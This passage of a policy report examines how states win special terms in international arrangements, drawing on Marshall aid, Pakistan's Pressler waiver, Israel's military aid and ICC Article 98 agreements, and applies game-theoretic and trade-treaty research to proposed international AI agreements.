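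The Americans refused to give aid "piecemeal" or to treat Britain as a special case, according to *The impression is growing… that the United States is hard* (Folly, 2012). An exception for Britain would have given France and Italy a reason to ask for their own, and Congress might then have faced a dozen separate requests instead of one plan.

Bevin thought Britain's past sacrifices had earned it better treatment. He blamed the country's troubles on the sudden end of American wartime supplies and on the terms of the loan that followed, and he resented hearing that British workers were lazy. But those sacrifices gave him little to bargain with. In January he had complained to colleagues that Britain had "no credits, coal or goods" to offer in foreign negotiations, according to the UK Cabinet's *Cabinet Minutes* (1947).

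By the third meeting, on 26 June, he was asking for less. He wanted to know whether Washington would support Britain and the other Europeans if the Soviet Union stayed out, and Clayton said it would. The government said little about the talks in public. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament on 1 July that Clayton had "brought no message" from Washington about Marshall's offer.

Britain also used the talks to seek relief from an older obligation. The United States had agreed to lend it $3.75 billion, on condition that from 15 July 1947 foreigners could change the pounds they earned in current trade into dollars. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, worried about that date. According to the American *Summary of Third Meeting of Under Secretary Clayton and Ambassador* (1947), he asked whether Britain could get relief in individual cases without going to Congress, and Clayton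 confirmed that it could. A Treasury official expected to need temporary relief for countries that had not reached an agreement with Britain by the deadline, and thought it might have to use the escape clause for India. The American ambassador, Lewis Douglas, asked for early notice and promised to keep it confidential.

The next day, Douglas (1947) explained the limits of this concession in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*. He and Clayton read "exceptional cases" in the loan agreement to mean pounds owned by particular countries. They had told the British that broad relief would need a decision by Congress.

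Britain soon needed a broader exception than officials could grant quietly. Holders of pounds rushed to change them into dollars, and on 20 August, five weeks after the deadline, the government broke the rule by suspending the right to do so. Washington then accepted the suspension as an emergency measure but froze the last $400 million of the loan until December.

Britain received about $3.2 billion in Marshall aid, more than any other country and roughly a quarter of the total. This was mostly because of Britain's size. It received about $64 per person, compared with about $110 in the Netherlands.

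The evidence of special treatment is better for September 1949, when Britain was short of dollars again and its ministers met American and Canadian ministers in Washington. The Americans agreed to let Britain spend its Marshall dollars on a wider range of goods, and Britain used some of them to buy Canadian wheat, although American farmers had a surplus to sell. British officials had wanted to keep the other Marshall countries out of these talks. In the spring of 1950, they noted that the Americans were approaching Britain as a partner on general questions for the first time since the war.

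American pressure over the common programme continued despite the partnership. In *Memorandum of Conversation, by the United States High Commissioner for Germany (McCloy)*, McCloy reported that Sir Stafford Cripps, Dalton's successor, was complaining in January 1950 about the "schoolboy lecture" manner in which the United States intervened in European trade and currency questions.

Washington lost little by stopping the aid. Marshall aid needed a new appropriation each year, and Britain's ended in January 1951, ahead of schedule, because its reserves had recovered. Washington probably also lost little by refusing Britain separate aid in 1947. After the refusal, Bevin concentrated on organising the joint European reply that the Americans had asked for.

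### Pakistan's waiver and the yearly certificate

In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan under the law on enrichment equipment. That December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance.

Congress then wrote an exception for Pakistan alone, which became law on 29 December 1981 (U.S. Code). The president could waive the ban if he found that aid to Pakistan was in the American national interest. He did not have to find that Pakistan had stopped or slowed its uranium enrichment. The Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion over six years, split roughly equally between economic aid and credits for buying arms. Pakistan also bought 40 F-16 fighters. A second six-year package, worth about $4 billion, was to run from 1988 to 1993.

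The waiver had a *sunset clause*, meaning it would end on a set date unless Congress renewed it. Congress kept moving the date, as the amendment history in the U.S. Code shows.

| Year of the law | Last date for waived aid |
|---|---|
| 1981 | 30 September 1987 |
| 1987 | 1 April 1990 |
| 1989 | 1 April 1991 |
| 1990 | 1 April 1992 |

Congress let Pakistan's waiver lapse only once, for about twelve weeks in late 1987. That summer, American agents had arrested a man for trying to buy special steel for Pakistan's enrichment programme. Congress renewed the waiver in December for another two years, although Pakistan kept the programme.

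In 1985 Congress added a second test, known as the Pressler amendment. According to the Arms Control Association, the president had to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Some senators had wanted a stricter test, which Pakistan would have failed if it was developing a bomb. Under the version that passed, Pakistan could make all the parts and still qualify, as long as the president could say that it did not possess the finished device.

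Pakistan accepted the amendment to keep receiving aid. *The correct narrative on Pressler* (2017), written by a Pakistani nuclear historian for Dawn, claims that American officials indicated to Pakistan that the certificates would continue for as long as the aid package lasted. If so, they promised to certify facts that no one could know until several years later.

Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush issued the certificates until 1989. During those years Pakistan learned to enrich uranium to weapons grade and tested bomb designs without nuclear material. In 1987 A. Q. Khan, who ran the enrichment work, told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb, though he later denied it. By then American intelligence agencies believed that Pakistan could assemble one quickly. The certificates may have been literally true, but they showed little about how close Pakistan was to having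 a bomb.

In October 1990 Bush did not issue the certificate, and most economic and military aid to Pakistan stopped. The older waiver was still available, since Bush had found earlier that year, in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, that the aid was in the national interest through 1 April 1991. But aid required both the waiver and the certificate.

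American officials believed that Pakistan had gone further in 1990, during a crisis with India, and had made cores for bombs. Many Pakistanis pointed instead to the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, which ended in February 1989. Both probably mattered, since the new evidence made the certificate harder to sign and the withdrawal meant the United States had less to lose by refusing.

The cut-off stopped delivery of 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered, and Pressler told the Senate in 1995 that they were still undelivered (Congressional Record (1995)). Pakistan had paid roughly $650 million towards the aircraft. In 1998 the United States agreed to settle the claim with about $325 million in cash and further compensation in goods, including wheat. The cut-off also meant that the United States lost much of its contact with a generation of Pakistani officers who would otherwise have trained in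 America.

The executive branch softened the cut-off by interpreting the amendment to cover government aid and government sales but not arms that Pakistan bought commercially under licence, so Pakistan could still buy spare parts. A State Department lawyer defended this interpretation to a Senate committee in July 1992 (Matheson (1992), in *State Dept. Legal Adviser Explains Pressler Amendment*). In 1995 Congress also exempted most economic aid.

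Pressler put non-proliferation first, so he opposed weakening his amendment for the sake of economic aid or cooperation against drugs and terrorism. In a 1995 speech published by govinfo, the US government's document archive, another senator replied that the amendment had failed after five years and had penalised only one side in a regional arms race. India faced no such yearly test and later got its own nuclear waiver.

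Reagan's officials had argued that a well-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a nuclear bomb, and that aid gave Washington some influence over the country. Pakistan's nuclear programme advanced while it received aid, which counts against the first claim. But the programme also continued after the aid stopped, so an earlier cut-off might not have prevented a bomb either. Pakistan did not test one until May 1998, about two weeks after India's tests. Congress then let the president waive the resulting sanctions indefinitely, along with the Pressler amendment. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington again needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan and lifted the sanctions.

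### Israel's terms for military aid

Israel gets most of its American military aid as Foreign Military Financing (FMF), grants that foreign governments use to buy American weapons. Under a ten-year memorandum that took effect in October 2018, the United States promised $33 billion in these grants, or $3.3 billion a year, and $5 billion for missile defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025). Several of the terms on which Israel receives and spends the grants are unusual.

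| | Usual terms | Israel's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Instalments | The whole grant within 30 days of the budget law |
| Place of purchase | The United States | Partly Israel until the 2028 budget year |
| Large orders | Funds available for the full cost at the start | Payments spread over future years' grants |

Congress has ordered early payment of Israel's aid every year since the 1991 budget. The money goes into an interest-bearing account at the Federal Reserve, and Israel has used the interest partly to pay off debts to the US government. Most other recipients get their aid in instalments, according to Scoop's *U.S. Foreign Aid*, an opinion article critical of the arrangement.

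The value of being paid early depends on interest rates. Suppose the alternative were four equal instalments at the start of each quarter, so that the average dollar arrived four and a half months later. At 4% interest, early payment would be worth:

$3.3 billion × 4% × 4.5/12 ≈ $50 million a year

The US Treasury has to borrow the money sooner, which costs American taxpayers a similar amount. This adds about 1.5% to the grant but isn't included in the headline figure.

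The right to spend at home has been worth much more. Under the previous memorandum, Israel could spend up to 26.3% of its grant on Israeli-made equipment, or about $867 million a year on a $3.3 billion grant (Simon, 2026). The present memorandum phases this right out by the 2028 budget year. Israel's allowance for 2025 was $450.3 million, or 13.6% of the grant.

In practice, the exception has sometimes been broader than its terms. GAO's *U.S. Military Aid Spent In-Country* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Pentagon had reimbursed Israel for fuel, maintenance and ammunition, although the law allowed home spending only on advanced weapons. In April 2024, with the phase-out under way, Congress passed a wartime grant of $3.5 billion and let Israel spend at least $769.3 million of it on Israeli equipment, about 22% of the grant and close to the share allowed before the phase-out.

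Israeli arms companies have also adapted to the phase-out. Some have opened American subsidiaries, which can compete for grant-funded contracts if they meet US requirements. Some of the work moves to factories in Texas or Mississippi, and the Israeli parent keeps some of the business. This benefits American workers, which was one purpose of the change.

Multi-year financing lets Israel order more than it could buy with one year's grant. It began with an arms package after the 1973 war, and Israel can now schedule payments against money that Congress has not yet approved. For the F-35 fighter, a group of banks can pay the manufacturer when Israel defers a payment, and the US government later repays the banks from future grants. Egypt had a similar arrangement, which the Obama administration decided in 2015 to end.

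This makes the aid harder to stop. If the grants ended with the memorandum in September 2028, Israel would have to pay for its existing orders itself, borrow elsewhere or cancel them. The Congressional Research Service warns that cancellation could leave both governments liable for costs. In April 2025 Israel had 751 active purchases through the US government, worth $39.2 billion, though it had already paid for part of that.

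Congress writes these terms into the budget, and it has largely followed each memorandum even though the memoranda are not legally binding. Unlike the terms for Pakistan, they do not depend on the president certifying anything about Israel each year. Since 2008, however, before the United States exports defence equipment to any other Middle Eastern country, the president has had to determine that the sale will not harm Israel's "qualitative military edge", its technological advantage over neighbouring forces. Presidents have also compensated Israel for such sales. In 2010, for example, the Obama administration agreed to sell Israel 20 more F-35s after a large sale to Saudi Arabia.

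A president can still delay weapons, as Joe Biden did in May 2024 when he held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs to Israel over their possible use in Rafah, in southern Gaza. Donald Trump released the bombs in January 2025. When his government froze foreign aid that month, it exempted Israel and Egypt.

Supporters in Congress see the aid as help for a vital regional partner, and some accused Biden of imposing an "arms embargo" on an ally at war. They can also point to military benefits, since the US Army has bought Israeli systems to protect its tanks. Critics object to arming Israel without stricter conditions while its strikes kill civilians in Gaza. They have had little success in Congress, and in April 2025 the Senate voted 83 to 15 and 82 to 15 against taking up two resolutions to block arms sales.

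Israel's early payment takes no money from other recipients such as Jordan, but a larger Israeli share of a fixed aid budget would. When officials negotiated the present memorandum, Israel already received about 40% of all American military grants and had sought as much as $45 billion over ten years. Daniel Shapiro, one of the American negotiators, recalled explaining that a much larger grant would mean deep cuts for Egypt and Jordan and probably the end of several smaller programmes.

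Formal negotiations on the next memorandum had not begun by May 2025. Some Israeli lawmakers and outside experts wanted to keep or raise the aid, while others preferred to gradually replace grants with joint projects. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has said Israel should wean itself off American security aid, and in January 2026 he spoke of ending it within ten years. Even a phase-out would probably need a new agreement, because Israel has already signed contracts that run past 2028. Boeing, for instance, is due to deliver the first of 25 new F-15s in 2031.

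### Aid and the International Criminal Court

The United States has also used aid to obtain an exception for itself. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which began work in July 2002, can try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity committed on a member's territory, even if their own country has not joined. The court could therefore try an American soldier accused of a war crime in Kenya, although the United States is not a member.

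The Bush administration asked governments to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court without US consent. It relied on Article 98 of the court's founding treaty, which bars the court from requesting a surrender that would break certain agreements between the country holding a suspect and the country that sent the suspect there.

Congress supplied the pressure in the American Service-Members' Protection Act of August 2002. From July 2003 the act barred military aid to members of the court, with exceptions:

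- NATO members, Taiwan and "major non-NATO allies" such as Japan and Australia kept their aid automatically.
- The president could waive the ban for a country that had signed an agreement protecting Americans from the court.
- He could also waive it for any other member if he found that to be important to the national interest.

None of these exceptions needed yearly certification. A country that signed could keep its waiver while its agreement lasted, and either side could usually end the agreement with a year's notice.

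On 1 July 2003 the administration suspended military aid to 35 countries. About $48 million was at stake that year, an average of less than $1.4 million per country. Colombia, which had much more to lose in later years, signed in September. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa refused. In December 2004 Congress extended the penalty to some economic aid, again with waivers.

By the end of 2006 the United States counted just over 100 agreements, more than 40 of them with members of the court. More than 50 governments had publicly refused to sign. Some that signed never ratified, including Romania, the first to sign.

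Judith Kelley, a political scientist at Duke University, used the campaign to test whether governments keep international commitments when breaking them would bring a reward. In *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), she compared governments that signed with governments that did not. Governments that already supported the court were more likely both to join it and to refuse the American request, so she used statistical analysis to try to separate the effect of membership from that of existing support. She also considered the strength of the rule of law in each country.

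Kelley found that members were less likely to sign, especially if they had a strong rule of law. She concluded that many governments cared about the court itself and about keeping their word, not only about their material interests. The exemptions in the American law complicate this a little, because Germany could refuse without losing any aid, which makes its refusal weaker evidence of principle than Kenya's. Governments with aid to lose also refused, though the sums were often small enough that they could afford the loss.

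The Bush administration argued that American forces served all over the world and needed protection from politically motivated prosecutions by a court their country had not accepted. It said it was using an exception already in the treaty, Article 98. Critics replied that the article was meant for narrower arrangements, such as those governing troops stationed abroad, and that a member could not promise to shield all Americans without undermining the court. In September 2002 the European Union judged the American draft inconsistent with members' obligations but said it would accept agreements limited to people whom the US government had sent abroad.

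The strongest pressure to stop the penalties came from within the US government. General Bantz Craddock, who commanded US forces in Latin America, told Congress in 2005 that eleven countries in the region had lost military training, and warned that China was offering its own. The next year, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the policy to shooting oneself in the foot. The penalties fell on countries the Pentagon wanted to work with, many of which had found they could manage without the money.

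Bush waived the training ban for 21 countries in October 2006, and Congress repealed that part of the law the same month. Congress lifted the remaining ban on military aid in January 2008 and let the economic penalty lapse in 2009. The United States gave up little by dropping the penalties, because the agreements it had already signed stayed in place. Governments that had refused to sign an agreement could then get aid without one.

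## Arguments for and against special terms

Kenya could refuse to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court partly because it had little military aid to lose. A state's chances of getting special terms in an AI arrangement similarly depend on how much it would lose by staying out compared with how much the others would lose without it.

### What a state can bargain with

A state has the most leverage when it supplies an input that the others can't soon replace. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But a large market share gives a state less leverage if it depends on the other side for something else. Taiwan relies on American weapons, so it can hardly threaten to withhold chips from the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives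 Washington some legal control over their sale.

The Gulf states' main assets are energy and capital. Iranian attacks on data centres have made the energy less valuable, because customers now have to consider whether computers in the Gulf are safe. *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, reports that the UAE said in September it was reconsidering the design of its main AI campus and might spread the facilities out. G42 maintained that construction was going to plan.

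Capital is easier to move. In June the Emirati investor MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance and Mistral announced plans to expand a French computing project to as much as 3 gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral. In September the UAE announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany, including about a gigawatt of data centres. The Gulf states also need European customers, because American restrictions limit whom their data centres can serve. AGSI argues that European AI companies are a good fit because they don't raise the same security concerns as Chinese ones.

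A country with a technical lead can also win special terms, as Britain did when it gained early access to models for testing. The lead loses value once other countries can do the same work. If Congress gave the American testing institute a budget as large as its British counterpart's, the US government would have less reason to let the British see a model first.

A government with none of these assets can still match its domestic rules to what the supplier wants, as Australia did to get its exemption from American arms licensing. This works only if the supplier has said what it wants. Poland could not do this to join the top tier of the 2025 chip rule, because the Commerce Department never explained how a country could join.

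Finally, a state can threaten to use another supplier. This can work even if the state doesn't prefer the alternative, as long as the first supplier believes it might switch. Kenya could tell an American company that without special terms it would run a Chinese model on its own computers, and the company could not easily dismiss this. The threat would be weaker for the best chips, because China can't make enough of them to meet its own demand.

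### A worked example with ten states

Suppose ten states agree on a safety rule and share a pool of computing power. Each state that complies fully makes all ten, itself included, safer by an amount worth 1 to each. The burden of complying is 3 for each of nine states and 12 for the tenth, perhaps because it has a large AI industry to restrain. A state that stays out still benefits from the others' compliance but loses access to the shared computing, which is worth 6 to it.

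On full terms, the tenth state would get 10 − 12 = −2 inside the agreement and 9 − 6 = 3 outside, so it stays out. Each of the other nine gets 9 − 3 = 6.

If the others instead offer it half terms, it does half as much, at half the cost, and provides half the benefit. It then gets 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 inside the agreement, more than the 3 it gets outside, so it joins. Each of the others rises to 9.5 − 3 = 6.5, so the exception makes all ten better off.

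The trouble starts when another state asks for the same.

| Who has half terms | Each state on full terms | Each of the nine on half terms | The tenth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the tenth stays out | 6 | – | 3 |
| The tenth only | 6.5 | – | 3.5 |
| The tenth and one other | 6 | 7.5 | 3 |
| The tenth and two others | 5.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| All ten | – | 3.5 | −1 |

A state that moves from full to half terms saves 1.5 in costs and loses only 0.5 in safety. It gains 1 whatever the others do, so all nine states on full terms have a reason to ask for half terms. If one request succeeds, the states still on full terms return to 6, the same as without the tenth state. If a second succeeds, they fall to 5.5, which is worse than if they had never made an exception for the tenth. After four successful requests, the states that won half terms are also back at 6.

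This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly how much a state loses if it is excluded. The tenth state accepts half terms only if it would lose more than 5.5. If a rival supplier reduced that loss to 5, the state would stay out even on half terms. If the loss were more than 11, it would accept full terms and need no exception. If the loss were below 2, the other nine states would have no reason to comply either.

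The example also assumes that everyone can see each state's costs. If they can't, a state with a cost of 3 can claim a cost of 12, and the others can't tell a justified request from a copied one. Another assumption is that halving a state's duty halves its cost. But a state that had to build an inspection agency before it could comply at all might pay nearly as much for half terms as for full ones.

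The other nine states could instead pay the tenth to comply fully. It would need at least 5 to get from −2 to the 3 it could have outside the arrangement. If the nine split this equally, each would pay about 0.56 and keep about 6.44. This is almost as good as 6.5, and the safety rule would have no exception. However, another state might then ask for money too.

### Wider membership without weaker rules

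The main argument for special terms is that they bring in states that would otherwise stay out. Many scholars of international cooperation have assumed that adding reluctant states would force everyone to accept a weaker rule.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom set out a version of that view in 1998. For example, eleven states around a polluted sea, ranked from least to most tolerant of pollution, might vote on a single limit for everybody. If all eleven take part, the limit that can win a majority is the one the sixth state prefers. If only the five greenest take part, the third state's preference wins, and the limit is much stricter.

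Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced this result to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If two states around the sea want it clean and a third doesn't, he saw no reason why adding the third should make the first two pollute more, since their extra pollution would not benefit it. A treaty could make all three better off by setting low limits for the first two and a higher limit for the third that is still below its current emissions.

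In his formal model, one state drafts a treaty that sets a separate limit for each member. The drafter has to give each of the others just enough to make it sign and comply. In one of his examples, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

| Emissions | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| The drafter | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other willing states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
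| The reluctant fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The three willing states cut their emissions further if the reluctant state joins the treaty than if it stays out. The reluctant state's cut raises the treaty's value to them above the minimum needed to keep them in, so the drafter can ask them for deeper cuts. Each of these deeper cuts also benefits the other members, who can then accept deeper cuts themselves.

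In the model, the state that writes the text also gains an advantage. When all five states have identical interests, the drafter keeps 49% of its preferred emissions, while the others keep 25%. Britain could benefit in this way if it drafts the Manchester Compact, as it wants to. So could the United States and China, which would run the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

The obvious objection is that states could free ride. In the five-state example, the reluctant state would be slightly better off outside the treaty, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any. It signs only because Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. He acknowledges that this is a limitation, since most real treaties need only some of the invited states to ratify. An AI agreement that controlled access to computing could give states another reason to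 join, like the exclusion cost in the worked example, but only while outsiders couldn't get good chips elsewhere.

Some rules have to be identical for every participant. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on goods such as frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated. A format for exchanging AI test results is useful only if everyone adopts it. A limit on the size of training runs doesn't have to be the same everywhere, although most proposals for frontier AI treaties set a single limit.

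Later research doesn't fully support either side. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the supposed trade-off too simple, because an agreement can be demanding in one respect, such as how specific its duties are, and lenient in another. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups do settle for shallower terms in their first trade agreement, because their members want different things, but they don't expect the same in follow-up agreements. An AI agreement would be a first one, so their argument is a reason to start with a small group.

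The case for giving a state special terms depends on whether it would have joined on ordinary ones. The exceptions in the Council of Europe's convention have so far secured signatures but no ratifications from the governments that threatened to stay out.

### Unequal costs and room to escape

A second argument is that equal duties can burden states very unequally. A ban on large training runs would deprive the United States of future products but take almost nothing from Malawi. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes a single agreement for everyone as wasting incentives, since it offers all states the same deal however much compliance burdens them. Separate deals avoid the waste but take much more negotiation. Ten states would need 45 agreements, instead of one, to cover every pair. They would need nine if the United States negotiated separately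 with each of the others, an approach close to the one it has tried since it dropped the chip tiers.

The weakness of this argument is that states report their own costs, and every government can find an industry that would suffer. A claim is more convincing if outsiders can check it, for example against the number of chips in a country or the share of electricity its data centres use. Some of the costs a government complains about may also be intended, such as a safety rule slowing its most dangerous AI projects.

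The third argument is that governments may accept a stricter rule if they can sometimes suspend it, because they don't know what pressures they will face in ten years. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled this for trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, an industry hurt by imports sometimes puts so much pressure on its government that the government would rather break the agreement than keep to it. An escape clause lets the government raise its tariff temporarily without ending the agreement.

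Rosendorff and Milner found that an escape clause must require a government to give something up when it uses the clause. Suppose a government gains 1 from suspending a rule in an ordinary year and 10 in a crisis. If it gives up nothing, it suspends the rule every year. If it must give up 4, it does so only in a crisis. If it must give up 12, it never uses the clause, and in a crisis it may break the agreement. Giving something up also shows the other governments that its difficulty is real and that it wants to stay in the agreement.

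Few special terms in AI work this way. G42 gives up nothing each time it uses its exemption from chip licensing, and a party to the Council of Europe's convention gives up nothing when it treats a project as a national security matter. Rosendorff and Milner's argument also concerns a clause that any member can use, so it does not directly support an exception for one named state, which keeps its advantage in good years as well as bad ones.

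### Promises that are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give the best-known warning about agreements that require little of their members. They were answering scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly keep their treaty promises without much threat of punishment. The Chayeses attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, weak administration or changed circumstances, and thought consultation would work better than sanctions.

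Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion drawn from it. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that has not cut its support for music, and hears similarly few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may have good compliance records because they choose treaties they can keep without effort.

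They therefore defined the *depth* of an agreement as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishments. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. If they agree to cut it by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation couldn't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

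Special terms make this problem worse because they can reduce how much a promise requires without changing its stated goal. Under Sánchez's reading of NATO's 5% pledge, Spain needed to spend 2.1% of GDP. It spent 2% in 2026, so it could come close to full compliance with almost no additional spending. Parties to a safety agreement that exempted military projects could likewise report perfect compliance while the most dangerous systems remained outside it.

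Defenders of special terms reply that a shallow promise can be a first step. A state that accepts inspectors at a few civilian data centres learns how inspection works, and may accept it at more sites later. This sometimes happens, but it can't be assumed. A useful test is to forecast, before a state joins, what its AI industry and regulators would probably do without the agreement, and then compare that with what they do after it joins. If its developers already test their models, a promise to test adds almost nothing. Such forecasts are uncertain because AI can change enough in a year to make any baseline out of date, but compliance rates alone are even less informative about what the agreement changed.

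### Copied exceptions and leaks

The worked example shows why members worry about precedent. Each repeat of an exception leaves everyone else worse off, and the state that granted the first can find it hard to refuse a second. India's nuclear waiver and the allies' exceptions under CoCom both gave other governments an argument for their own requests.

A later side deal can also reduce the value of what other states received for concessions they have already made. Suppose Chile cuts its tariffs in return for better access to the American market, and the United States then gives Peru even better access. Chile's access is now worth less, but it has already cut its tariffs. *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT/WTO* (Staiger, 2004) finds that two trade rules, non-discrimination and reciprocity, together protect outsiders against such deals. Non-discrimination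 requires a country that offers one member a better tariff to offer it to all members. Under reciprocity, members exchange concessions of equal value.

An AI agreement could adopt its own non-discrimination rule, making any special term for one member available to the rest. This would deter casual favours, but in the worked example it would also block the useful special term for the tenth. The nine would keep the tenth out, because that gives them 6 each, while half terms for everyone would give them 3.5.

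The usual reply to the precedent argument is that other states would have made their claims anyway. South Korea, for example, wanted nuclear submarines long before AUKUS. The test is whether a request began or grew after the first exception, and whether officials granted it for reasons they had previously rejected. A government that only mentions the earlier case may be using it as a convenient argument.

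A more practical objection is that a state with favourable access can pass chips, computing time or model files to others, by choice or through poor security. If 5% of the 35,000 advanced chips that the United States authorised for G42 in 2025 were diverted, that would be 1,750 chips, far more than the November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre devote to Chinese customers without a licence. A developer can also move its riskiest work into the country with the lightest obligations.

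Excluding a state doesn't stop leaks altogether, since smugglers also operate in countries without special terms. A favoured state at least has something to lose if it is caught. The relevant comparison is therefore between leakage with and without the exception, which a supplier can make only if it knows where its chips are.

### States without leverage

The fairness objection is that special terms go to the states that can demand them, which are seldom the ones that most need them. In the worked example, two states both face a compliance cost of 12. The first would lose only 6 if excluded from the shared computing, because it has some chips of its own, and it gets half terms. The second has no alternative and would lose 12. On full terms it gets −2 inside the agreement and 9 − 12 = −3 outside, so it joins at a loss, and the others have no selfish reason to help it.

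So the state that depends most on the arrangement gives up the most. Gilligan's model has a milder form of this pattern. The reluctant state keeps about two-thirds of its preferred emissions, while three willing states that did not write the treaty keep about 11% of theirs. A government that sees this may conclude that it should act reluctant.

One reply is that an unfair agreement can still be better than none. In the first version of the example, the exception leaves every state better off than before, including those on full terms. That is a good answer to a member that resents another member's special terms, but not to a state that joined at a loss because it had no choice.

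Other international agreements base special terms partly on need, so a state can qualify without having anything to bargain with. Climate agreements recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries take on more if they have done more to cause the problem and are better able to act. World trade rules give developing countries longer deadlines and lighter obligations. These trade terms cause disputes because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have largely decided for themselves whether they count as developing. China claimed that status for years while it became the world's largest exporter, and said only in September 2025 that it would not seek special treatment in new negotiations.

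One possible test of a special term in an AI agreement is whether a state with the same burdens but no chips, money or rival supplier could also get it. An allowance for countries with few qualified inspectors would pass, but the UAE's chip terms would fail because they rest on a defence partnership and an investment pledge that few poorer countries could match. The European governments that complained of second-tier status in 2025 at least had commissioners to argue their case and a large market to bargain with.

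### China's open invitation

China has made unfairness a theme of its AI diplomacy. It opposes exclusive groupings and offers developing countries an alternative. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

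On 17 June 2026, as the G7 leaders finished discussing access for "trusted partners", Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China was speeding up work on the organisation and invited all countries to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this invitation, and China's free or cheap models, with the American idea of a restricted list.

The offer has advantages for a country like Kenya. Nobody has to qualify as trusted to download a model, and a government that has downloaded one can keep using it even if relations with Beijing deteriorate, whereas an American company can close an account in minutes.

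But equal membership doesn't mean equal influence. China is drafting the plan and would host the organisation, and Gilligan's model suggests that a drafter can gain a lot. The invitation also comes with no known safety duties, so it is very shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. China's practice is less open than its principle. It licenses exports of rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. When India applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China insisted on equal criteria while relying on a special argument for its own reactor sales to Pakistan.

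An open offer also makes it harder for the United States to trade access for safety commitments. In the worked example, China's offer means that states lose less if they are excluded. Once that loss is small enough, they leave the agreement or demand better terms to stay. This would hold even if China's motives were entirely generous.

### The middle powers' case for acting together

Rich or technically advanced countries that are far behind the United States and China have a different complaint. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the case more broadly at Davos in January 2026, arguing that countries that negotiate one by one with a dominant power do so from weakness and end up competing to be the most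 accommodating.

The UAE and its neighbours are in roughly that position with American chips. If one government offers Washington investment, the next has to offer more, and they could avoid outbidding each other by agreeing on a common offer. The possible members also have complementary assets, since the Netherlands makes lithography machines, South Korea makes memory chips, Britain tests models and the Gulf states have money.

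In the worked example, each remaining member loses 1 if one of the nine ordinary states leaves, and 3, half of what it had, if three leave together. A joint threat to leave is therefore serious, but the three that leave would each fall from 6 to 0 because they would lose the shared computing. The others might not believe the threat unless the three had computing of their own, which gives Canada and Europe a reason to pool supercomputers even though their machines are small by American standards.

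Washington could also weaken a coalition of this kind by offering its most useful member the sort of special term the coalition opposes, and that member would gain more by accepting than by staying loyal. If the Netherlands accepted guaranteed access to frontier models in return for tighter controls on ASML, the remaining members would lose their strongest source of leverage. The coalition depends on its members turning down such offers, and there is no evidence yet that they would.

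Even if middle powers bargain together successfully, AI won't necessarily become safer. They could use their leverage to demand independent testing and notice before their access is cut off, or to demand more chips with less scrutiny.

### Two tests from trade

There are still too few AI agreements to test statistically. For trade, there are decades of data on more than a hundred countries, and two studies are relevant to special terms.

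Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested the claim that flexibility leads states to join agreements and promise more. They studied antidumping rules, which let a government put an extra duty on imports sold at unfairly low prices if they injure domestic producers. Every WTO member has this right, but only a country with its own antidumping law and procedures can use it. The researchers could therefore compare countries with and without such a law.

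Simply comparing countries with and without antidumping laws would be misleading, because a government that already plans to join the WTO may pass such a law to prepare for membership. Kucik and Reinhardt used a statistical model that lets each decision influence the other. They found that joining did make countries more likely to adopt the law. After correcting for this, they still found that countries with the law were significantly more likely to join, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

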